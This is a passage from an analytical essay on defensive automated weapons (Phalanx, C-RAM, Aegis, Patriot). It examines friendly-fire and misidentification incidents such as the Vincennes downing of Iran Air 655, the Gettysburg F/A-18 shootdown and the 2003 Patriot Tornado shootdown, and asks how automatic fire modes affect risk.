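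The gun did work on January 30, 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired toward the Red Sea. A defense official confirmed to Navy Times that the missile came within a nautical mile of the ship (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reports that American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and that no ship had needed Phalanx since the interceptions began in late 2023.

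Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, reported that the interception happened about 1.6 kilometers from the ship and that Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 kilometers an hour. At that speed the missile was about five seconds from impact, compared with 42 seconds if it had been eight miles away. The official would not tell Navy Times why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped it, and it is unclear whether the gun was in automatic mode. If it was in manual mode, an operator must have approved the shot very quickly. The interception is good evidence that the gun can save a ship, but one success does not show how often it would fire on something harmless.

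### Three accidents and their causes

On February 25, 1991, shortly before the Gulf War ended, the Missouri and three other warships were shelling an Iraqi-held island when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at them. A British destroyer shot it down with its own missile. The Missouri had meanwhile released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that can confuse an incoming missile. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri, according to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. Most bounced off and left dents, but one went through a thin bulkhead and crossed a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

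The department attributes the burst to a malfunction but does not name the fault. Drifting chaff should be too slow to pass the gun's speed test, which is consistent with a fault, though chaff moves faster just after launch. The incident also shows that better identification would not remove the danger to ships behind the target, because even a burst at a real missile sends many rounds past it and the gun's threat test does not account for those ships.

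In the same war, American crews who chose their own targets made far deadlier mistakes. By the department's count, depleted-uranium rounds from American weapons struck 15 Bradley fighting vehicles and six tanks, and several of the soldiers inside died. Most of the vehicles were hit because tank crews mistook them for Iraqi ones in darkness, rain or blowing sand. Even trained crews with good sights can therefore fire on their own side when they choose the targets. These figures are not evidence that people make more mistakes per shot than Phalanx, because tank crews fired far more often.

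The second accident happened on June 4, 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. An American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, whose Phalanx locked on to the aircraft and shot it down. Both crew members ejected, and the Yugiri rescued them. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* says early accounts blamed a mechanical failure in the gun and later ones blamed human error. The length of the tow cable is still uncertain. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was 100 meters long.

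Japanese investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). A person gave the order, but without the information needed to make it a useful check. The machine also contributed, because it locked on to a friendly aircraft at 340 knots (175 meters a second) and its threat test could not identify the aircraft as friendly. The weather was clear, and everyone involved knew that an American aircraft was in front of the target.

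In the third accident, on October 12, 2007, a land-based anti-aircraft gun, a twin-barreled 35-millimeter Oerlikon, killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at a South African army training center. The first reports made the gun look like a robot out of control. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty.

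The official account is quite different. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defense minister told parliament that the crews had set all eight guns in the exercise to manual and were firing at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end of the row jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The other guns stood 20 meters apart, and the burst hit soldiers all along the row.

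A board of inquiry found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country. The inquiry and the police ruled out a software fault and human negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defense electronics company, disputed the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, that the end-stops, which should keep the gun from turning outside a fixed arc, seemed not to have been in place.

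No computer chose a target in this accident, so it is not evidence about machine target selection, and people are mistaken to cite it as an example of an autonomous weapon going wrong. It is relevant to making such weapons safer, because a physical stop that blocks the barrel works whether the fault lies in the software, the gearbox or the crew.

### Rockets and mortars over land

The US Army adapted Phalanx to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* calls this system C-RAM or Centurion. An army video by Staff Sergeant Adelita Mead shows a team with one of these guns at a base in Basrah, Iraq, in 2010.

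Recognizing the target is probably easier on land than at sea. A mortar bomb, or a simple rocket once its motor has burned out, has nobody aboard and follows an arc set almost entirely by gravity and air resistance. Aircraft don't normally fly that way. The radar can project the arc forward to estimate where the object will land, so the computer can check whether it threatens anything worth protecting. Israel's Iron Dome, which fires missiles instead of bullets, uses such estimates to ignore rockets heading for empty ground.

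Operators have little time to approve each shot. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile launched at 45 degrees to a range *R* stays in the air for √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.8 meters per second squared, or about 20 seconds for a range of 2 kilometers and 32 seconds for 5 kilometers. Some of that time passes before the radar has a reliable track, and the gun can reach the projectile only near the end of its flight. Still, a base commander usually knows when friendly helicopters are about to take off or land, and can keep the gun out of automatic mode for those minutes.

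The harder problem is where the rounds land. Most misses at sea fall into the water, but on land they may fall on a town, so the army uses ammunition that explodes in the air if it misses. Some risk remains because rounds can fail to explode. A four-second burst at 75 rounds a second is 300 rounds, and if one in a hundred failed, three live shells would land somewhere beyond the base. This can happen even when the gun has identified a real rocket and hit it.

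The people a defensive weapon puts at risk may also differ from the people it protects. When Iron Dome intercepts a rocket over an Israeli city, the debris falls on roughly the same population that the rocket threatened, and most residents would presumably accept that risk. A gun at a foreign base protects the soldiers inside, but its stray rounds may hit civilians outside whom the rocket did not threaten. Both uses are equally defensive, but the first is easier to justify.

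### Which features limit the harm

A short-range gun endangers fewer people than a long-range missile because it can hit only what is nearby, and its rounds slow down quickly. The Jarrett's rounds had lost most of their energy by the time they reached the Missouri, which is largely why they left dents. They would have done much more damage at a few hundred meters.

The type of target matters more, although speed alone is a crude way to identify it. The A-6E the Yugiri shot down was flying at little more than half the speed of a Houthi cruise missile. A crew that expected only fast missiles could have set the gun's lower speed limit above the aircraft's speed, if the gun's settings went that high. But a fighter can fly as fast as many cruise missiles, and many attack drones fly at only about 50 meters a second, no faster than a light aircraft. A navy that lowers the limit to stop drones removes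 much of the protection it gave harmless aircraft.

Open water makes close-in weapons safer to use as long as no friendly ships or harmless aircraft are nearby. The Missouri was in danger because warships often operate close together, and the Persian Gulf in 1987 had enough harmless air traffic to worry Brindel.

The defensive role has a smaller effect on accuracy. Phalanx ignores objects moving away from the ship, which a gun used to attack aircraft could not always do. This rule protects friendly aircraft that are leaving but not those that are arriving, like the A-6E.

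Phalanx's record also reflects how seldom crews let it act alone. Scharre and Horowitz pointed to decades of use without significant concerns, but the Stark's crew normally avoided automatic mode, and the Missouri's crew kept its guns in stand-by until a missile was on its way. Navies do not publish how many hours their guns spend in automatic mode, so outsiders cannot calculate an accident rate for those hours. The existing record provides very little evidence about the risk a crew would run by leaving the gun in automatic mode for weeks near an airport, even if the gun stayed on its ship and fired only at approaching objects.

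## Aegis: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

Phalanx can only hit targets within about a mile of the ship. Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, launches missiles at aircraft many miles away, in airspace that airliners and friendly jets may also be using. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes used it to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg used it to shoot down an American fighter.

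Both cases test the part of the defensive exemption that assumes force is safer or easier to justify when its purpose is to stop an attack. They provide little evidence about how well a machine selects targets, because the ship's captain decided to fire each time.

### How Aegis joins radar, identification and missiles

The Navy first fielded Aegis in 1983 and later put it on more than 80 warships, according to Scharre, in *Army of None*. An engagement goes roughly like this:

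1. The ship's main radar detects an object. Aegis gives the object a track number and keeps updating its range, height, speed and course.
2. Aegis questions the object by IFF and attaches any reply to the track. Replies in Mode II come from military aircraft. Military and civilian aircraft both reply in Mode III, and only friendly forces can reply in the encrypted Mode IV.
3. Other ships and aircraft send in their own tracks over a radio data link.
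4. The track receives an identity, such as "unknown, assumed enemy." An operator can enter it, or a computer called Command and Decision can assign it under rules that the crew has switched on.
5. An operator or the computer assigns a missile to the track. Near the end of the missile's flight, the ship points a narrow radar beam at the target and the missile homes in on the reflection.

Aegis is much better at measuring an aircraft's position and movement than at identifying it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this still required human judgment. He wrote this in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

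### From manual to automatic fire

Aegis has four settings for firing. In manual, people carry out every step. In Semi-Auto, the computer does part of the preparation for a shot. Auto SM automates more of it, but a person must still act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires on any track that fits the rules unless someone stops it. Only Auto-Special makes Aegis an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

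The Navy calls the rules "doctrine statements," and a crew can run several at once. For example, the crew might use Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which leave little time to respond, and Auto SM against aircraft. The ship's officers start writing the statements months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. On arrival, the crew tests them with the missiles' firing circuits cut off to see whether anything harmless in the area would trigger a statement. Only the captain may activate them, unless the captain has delegated that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who directs the fight from the combat information center.

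Scharre watched a crew demonstrate all four settings at the Navy's Aegis training center in Virginia. A manual shot took less than a minute, Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key that cuts power to the missiles, and turned it back after each launch. The crew also destroyed one of its own simulated missiles in flight after Auto-Special had fired it.

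Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the center, told Scharre that he had sailed the Persian Gulf for months at a time with no doctrine active. He thinks manual control is good enough against one or two missiles and that Auto-Special is for an attack too large for the ten or twelve people on watch to handle. His practice is narrower than the exemption in the Pentagon's directive, because he would switch to automatic fire only after judging that a saturation attack was likely or under way.

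### The gunboat fight

On the morning of July 3, 1988, late in the Iran-Iraq War, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. The cruiser Vincennes, under Captain Will Rogers, went north to support the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. At about 9:45 Iranian time, one of the boats fired at the cruiser's helicopter. Rogers took both warships toward the boats at high speed. His superior asked him to make sure the boats were not leaving and was told that they were coming closer. The two warships opened fire at 10:13.

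During this fight the Vincennes entered Iran's territorial waters, which its rules of engagement prohibited unless it was pursuing an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty found that Rogers and his superiors had applied the rules correctly, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because Iranian boats had started the fight. But Rogers had closed in on the boats when he might have pulled the helicopter back instead. He had fair grounds for calling the ship's gunfire defensive, even though the ship was advancing into another country's waters.

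By 10:24 the Vincennes was one nautical mile (1.85 kilometers) from the centerline of Amber 59, a civilian airway from the Iranian city of Bandar Abbas to the Gulf's southern shore, so an airliner following it would fly almost straight at the ship. Rogers later gave the aircraft's steady approach as one of his reasons for thinking it hostile.

He had other reasons to expect an attack. Iraqi missiles had hit USS Stark the year before, and intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the July 4 weekend. On June 25, Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, where airliners and the air force shared an airfield. Iranian fighters had also taken off from there in April to join a battle with American forces in the same waters.

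### Seven minutes

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17. The Vincennes's computers recorded the plane's track and what the crew did at most of the consoles, so investigators could compare the data with the crew's accounts. The table gives distances in nautical miles and speeds in knots.

| Time | What Aegis recorded about the airliner | What the crew did or reported |
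|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, civilian code 6760 in Mode III | Labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | Tracks it and watches an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west |
| 10:19 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | Sends the first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, still only code 6760 | Reports a military code and an F-14; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
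| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | Tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
| 10:22 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Rogers holds fire as the aircraft passes 20 miles |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Reports that the aircraft is descending; Rogers decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots at launch | Rogers turns the firing key; two missiles leave 17 seconds later |

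The first missile hit the airliner after 21 seconds, at 13,500 feet and 8 miles from the ship. The aircraft had climbed steadily since takeoff and was inside its airway.

The crew's official message afterwards described an aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots, with a military code. Washington's first public account contained similar errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's statements with Fogarty's findings and showed that Crowe had wrongly described the aircraft as diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual corridor. Without the tapes, the crew's version might have been accepted. A military that keeps such data can check its crews' accounts whether or not it allows autonomous fire.

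### How an airliner became an F-14

The mistaken identity began with a setting on the IFF equipment. To question an aircraft, the identification supervisor had to place a "range gate" over it, which set the distance from which the equipment would accept replies. The gate did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor put it over Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left the track selected for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still set to accept replies from the airfield after the airliner had flown on.

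Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there had probably replied in Mode II with code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor announced an F-14, and another sailor put that label on the large screens in front of Rogers. Command and Decision, which ties each IFF reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

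The crew did consider that the aircraft might be civilian. The supervisor checked the airline schedule when the track first appeared but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness of the combat information center, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. At 10:21 an officer jumped up and told Rogers that the track was a "possible COMAIR," meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

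The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and worried that the gunboats were distracting the officers. He called out ranges and altitudes whenever the internal radio circuit was clear, and by the end he was shouting. Fogarty suggested that he might have misread his display and confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect.

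Two altitude readings taken ten seconds apart would have exposed the error. The airliner climbed 580 feet in the last 22 seconds before launch, so the readings would have differed by about 260 feet. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, pointed out that Rogers's chief adviser on air defense had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser did not check it because he trusted the sailors making the reports. This was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the crew relied on one another's reports instead of the machine's correct reading.

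The design of the displays made the mistake easier. The large screens could not show altitude. They also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an airliner 3.4 miles from the centerline looked off course. Rogers believed airliners normally kept to the center, and he counted the gap as a sign of hostility.

### The reused track number

The track number may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles to the northeast, had numbered it 4131, and within a minute or so the Vincennes's computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131, which freed 4474. At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester sent out a track numbered 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

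At 10:22 someone at one of the Vincennes's consoles selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, though it never went faster than about 385. Someone who still thought of 4474 as the airliner's number could have selected the wrong aircraft and reported its speed.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but an operator could still have looked up the old number. The explanation also doesn't account for the reported altitude. Fogarty traced the figure of 7,800 feet, at least in one sailor's memory, to the airliner's height as the wreck was falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit, but that cannot explain reports made before the launch.

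### Why nobody answered the warnings

The two American ships sent nine radio warnings. They sent five on a military distress frequency, although the task force had briefed crews that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The other four were on the civilian distress frequency, the last from the Sides. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to that frequency, since he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centers.

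Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have realized they were meant for him. The Vincennes's warnings on the civilian distress frequency addressed an "unknown aircraft" or "unidentified aircraft" and gave its course and speed. Only a warning from the Sides, less than a minute before the launch, included the aircraft's transponder code. The Vincennes could not easily ask air traffic control about the aircraft, because American ships in the Gulf each had only one suitable radio, which was tuned to the distress frequency and could take more than an hour to retune.

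Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On June 8, an American warship told a British Airways flight to turn, and the plane nearly collided with another airliner when it did.

The airliner's silence was therefore weak evidence of an attack. If an attacker would always ignore the warnings and a busy airline crew would miss them nine times in ten, silence raises the odds of an attack by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The rules of engagement gave silence far more weight. They required crews to identify an aircraft positively before firing unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent, and they allowed captains to act in self-defense if a potentially hostile aircraft kept coming after a warning and an attack seemed imminent.

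### The doubts aboard USS Sides

The crew of the Sides saw the same airliner on their own radar and read its civilian code. At least two of them thought it was a "Haj flight," the crews' nickname for the regular Iran Air service. They remembered saying so to the officer in charge of the fight, who did not recall hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft.

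The frigate's captain, Commander David Carlson, also decided that the aircraft was no threat. His reasons were that it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s were poor at attacking ships, it was giving off no radar signals, and earlier flights had been harmless. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol aircraft. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, which is highly critical of the Vincennes, says this happened only seconds before the launch.

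The Sides is the closest this case has to a control, since its crew had similar data and reached a different conclusion. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was crossing in front of it while flying almost directly at the Vincennes. Some of Carlson's reasons applied only to his own ship. Still, his crew's conclusion suggests that sailors could have read the situation correctly in the time available. Fogarty's timeline records no message telling Rogers of the frigate's doubts, even though the Vincennes had just taken tactical control of the Sides.

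The Pentagon punished nobody. Fogarty found no negligence, and although Crist imposed one administrative censure, the defense secretary had it withdrawn, according to a memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file. Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately. Fogarty rejected this, and the record supports him, since it shows a crew frightened by an aircraft it believed was an F-14.

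### Two readings of the same evidence

The first reading is that the people failed, not the machine. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported it this way even before the Pentagon released its findings. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data in his Command and Decision system, he "might not have engaged." Scharre goes further, arguing that more automation might have helped, because the information would not have overwhelmed a computer, and under well-written doctrine it should not have fired on an aircraft with a civilian code on a civilian route.

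Scharre's account contains one apparent error. He says that an Iranian F-14 took off shortly before or after the airliner and that the crew confused the two tracks. The investigation instead records a C-130 transport that took off about seven minutes after the airliner, at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. The crew therefore had no real F-14 to confuse with the airliner. This makes the human error look worse, which if anything helps Scharre's argument.

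The second reading starts from the orders in force before the airliner took off. The task force told its ships to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy." Crowe argued that the mistakes aboard the Vincennes had therefore made little difference. Even if nobody had reported an F-14, the aircraft would still have been a possible enemy, approaching and silent, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An enemy aircraft could use a civilian code, fly along an airway, and attack from 13,000 feet.

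Crowe meant this to defend Rogers, but it is a serious criticism of the orders. If accurate data could not have saved the airliner, then any ordinary flight from Bandar Abbas that missed the radio calls during a gunfight was at risk. Bandar Abbas had ten airline flights scheduled that day, compared with one F-14 patrol on each of the previous eight days. The gunfight made a military flight much more likely than usual, but the guidance applied the "assumed enemy" label on quiet days too. Crist later ordered the guidance corrected.

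Crist disagreed with Crowe about the false reports and thought the last one, that the aircraft was rapidly descending toward the ship, "may have been pivotal." His view fits Rogers's behavior better. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals, so he was still weighing evidence. Correct reports that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code could well have changed his mind, though they would not have proved it harmless.

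Both readings are partly right. Bad information probably made the difference, but only because the crew already presumed an attack and had to decide quickly. Rogers knew about the aircraft for 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. The same presumption would have shaped any rules the crew had written for a computer.

### What an automatic mode would have done

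Whether Auto-Special would have fired on the airliner depends on the rules a captain would have set that morning. The Pentagon has withheld parts of the ship's settings. The published parts include an automatic identification rule that labeled tracks "assumed enemy" only if they were above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. The airliner was far below both thresholds. None of the ship's automatic alerts went off during the engagement.

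The four rules below are invented, but a captain in the Gulf might have considered each of them.

| Aegis fires automatically on | Result for Flight 655 |
|---|---|
| Low, approaching objects faster than 450 knots | Holds fire |
| Any approaching "assumed enemy" within 20 miles that has ignored warnings | Fires about a minute and a half before Rogers did |
| The same, except aircraft in an airway with a civilian code | Holds fire |
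| Approaching aircraft that an operator has labeled as enemy fighters | Fires |

The first rule is for cruise missiles and would not have fired on the airliner, which was too slow and too high. The second turns the task force's guidance and Rogers's announced limit into settings. A computer applying it would have fired at 20 miles, where Rogers chose to wait.

The third rule is closest to what Scharre has in mind. A captain in July 1988 might well have rejected it. Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed civilian routes and used every type of code, and under the rules of engagement, a suicide attack by an aircraft that seemed to behave normally was "the most serious threat." Exempting civilian codes would have left the ship open to such an attack. The exemption may still have been the better choice, given how many airliners crossed the Gulf, but it means accepting a risk to the crew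 to protect strangers, and a computer cannot make that choice for the captain.

Under the fourth rule, the computer would have acted on the supervisor's mistake. Automating the shot does not remove human error if people still identify the target. It also removes chances to reconsider, since a supervisor would have had only the missile's 21-second flight to notice the mistake and destroy the missile.

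The Vincennes case is a better argument for automation that can stop a shot. The ship's computer already had the aircraft's altitude and IFF replies, so it could have warned Rogers that what his crew called a descending F-14 was climbing and had sent only a civilian code. Fogarty and Crowe proposed steps in this direction, such as showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. A warning like this needs no exemption for defense, because the computer never decides to fire, and it would be just as useful to a pilot on a bombing raid.

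### The Gettysburg

Scharre wrote that nothing similar had happened in the nearly thirty years since the Vincennes. He gave much of the credit to the Aegis crews' strict habits, intensive training and constant worry about accidents. That record ended in the Red Sea on December 22, 2024.

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. Hours earlier, the group had launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time, an F/A-18F that had been refueling other jets was coming in to land on the carrier. Its two crew members saw a missile leave the Gettysburg and assumed it was meant for a drone, but it then turned toward them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers later picked them up, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up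 Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

A second F/A-18F was about a minute behind. Its crew watched the first jet explode and a second missile turn toward them. The pilot switched on the afterburners while holding the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

The Gettysburg's crew had taken both jets for cruise missiles. The Navy released its investigation on December 4, 2025, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported. It describes failures in nearly every source of information that could have corrected the mistake:

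- The ship's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment. It was not working properly that night, and the sailors on watch did not know.
- The Link 16 data link, over which friendly aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
- The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
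- The radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar.
- The carrier and the cruiser gave the pilots conflicting information, and people aboard the Gettysburg missed or ignored calls to cease fire.

The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet." Commanders saw the danger too late to use the code word, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The crew was also out of practice with the rest of the group. The Gettysburg had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier. The ship was guarding airspace full of aircraft but had not helped plan their attack on Yemen. The investigators still blamed the captain. They concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given the information he had, that he had lost awareness of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it.

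### What had changed since 1988

Rogers's superiors called his decision prudent, but investigators found the Gettysburg captain's decision imprudent. Officials said they had held people to account. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes one who said the measures could range from taking away a sailor's watch qualification to proceedings under military law. The Navy did not publish the names or the punishments, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it was.

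The equipment also played a different role in the two incidents. The Vincennes's consoles displayed accurate data while the crew passed on false reports, whereas the Gettysburg's equipment failed to supply reliable identification. The Gettysburg's failure weakens the argument that a captain should simply trust the system. A computer programmed to spare every aircraft with a friendly IFF reply would have been no safer than a human crew if it never received the reply or could not match it to the track.

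An automatic mode might still have spared the two jets if it had fired only at fast objects. A fighter coming in to land normally flies far slower than a cruise missile, so this rule would probably have excluded the first jet. It is less certain that it would have excluded the second, because the pilot was accelerating to escape. But the same rule would have given no automatic protection from the Houthis' slow drones.

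In both 1988 and 2024, the crew was fighting or expecting a real attack and took an approaching aircraft to be part of it. The aircraft in 1988 was approaching because the ship was beside an airway, and the jets in 2024 were approaching because they had to land on the carrier the ship was protecting. When a weapon is near a runway, an airway or a flight deck, ordinary traffic approaches it just as attacking aircraft do.

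The attack also made mistakes more likely because it gave both crews a good reason to fire quickly and less time to check. In the Gettysburg's case, the group's own offensive was partly why so many friendly jets were in the air. A defensive purpose gave these captains a stronger justification for taking risks, but it did not help them identify the target more accurately.

The long gap between the two incidents is weaker evidence of safety than Scharre thought. For most of those years Aegis crews seldom had to fire on real attackers, and by Galluch's account a captain could sail for months with no doctrine active. More than 30 American warships later took part in the sustained fighting that exposed the system's faults. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The good habits Scharre described depend on regular practice, and the Gettysburg had missed much of its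 practice with the strike group.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. The repairs should make a ship less likely to miss a friendly jet's transponder signal. They do less for civilian aircraft, which cannot send the encrypted reply that identifies friendly aircraft. Flight 655's transponder worked throughout the flight and Aegis read it correctly, so the safety of the people aboard depended on the captain accepting a civilian code as a reason to wait.

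## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg themselves decided to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system left more of the decision to a computer. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. In the same weeks, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were guarding, and none did any damage. The Patriot's record in the invasion therefore provides some of the best evidence both for and against automatic defense.

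### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how an engagement works. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. The steps are roughly these:

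1. The radar detects an object, and the computer follows it as a track.
2. The computer compares the track's flight path and other features, including any IFF reply, with stored criteria. It then labels the track, for example as an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile (a short-range missile that flies in an arc) or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signals).
3. The crew sees a symbol for that label and can add whatever they know from other sources.
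4. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
5. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

The label also determines which rules of engagement apply. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, the batteries' job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A crew with no orders to shoot at aircraft could therefore fire at a plane that the computer had labeled a missile.

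Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the US military briefly deployed in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Emil Michael's argument that automatic fire carries little risk in space applies much better to Safeguard than to Patriot.

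Hawley took part in early studies that found Patriot's automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the mode. That changed after engineers gave Patriot a limited ability to stop ballistic missiles, which crews first used in combat against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

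Ballistic missiles push crews toward automatic fire because they leave so little time to respond. Ignoring air resistance, a missile launched at 45 degrees to a range of 150 kilometers is in the air for about 175 seconds and lands at about 1,200 meters a second. The operator cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the radar needs some of it to establish a track and the interceptor needs some to reach its target. Several missiles at once would also divide the crew's attention. Hawley, who criticizes the Army's use of automatic mode, agrees that people cannot carry out the steps of such an engagement themselves.

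### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, the second of two Royal Air Force Tornados was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and got none. With about a minute to decide, they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

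This account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes an RAF board of inquiry's findings. The board found eight contributory factors. One was that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a jet descending toward its base, because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

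Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's encrypted Mode 4 transponder before the flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.

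The lack of a reply may also have seemed more informative than it was. The computer already used it as one of the features for classifying a track as a missile, so a crew that treated it as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

The battery was also operating mostly alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working independently of its headquarters, not that a machine was in charge.

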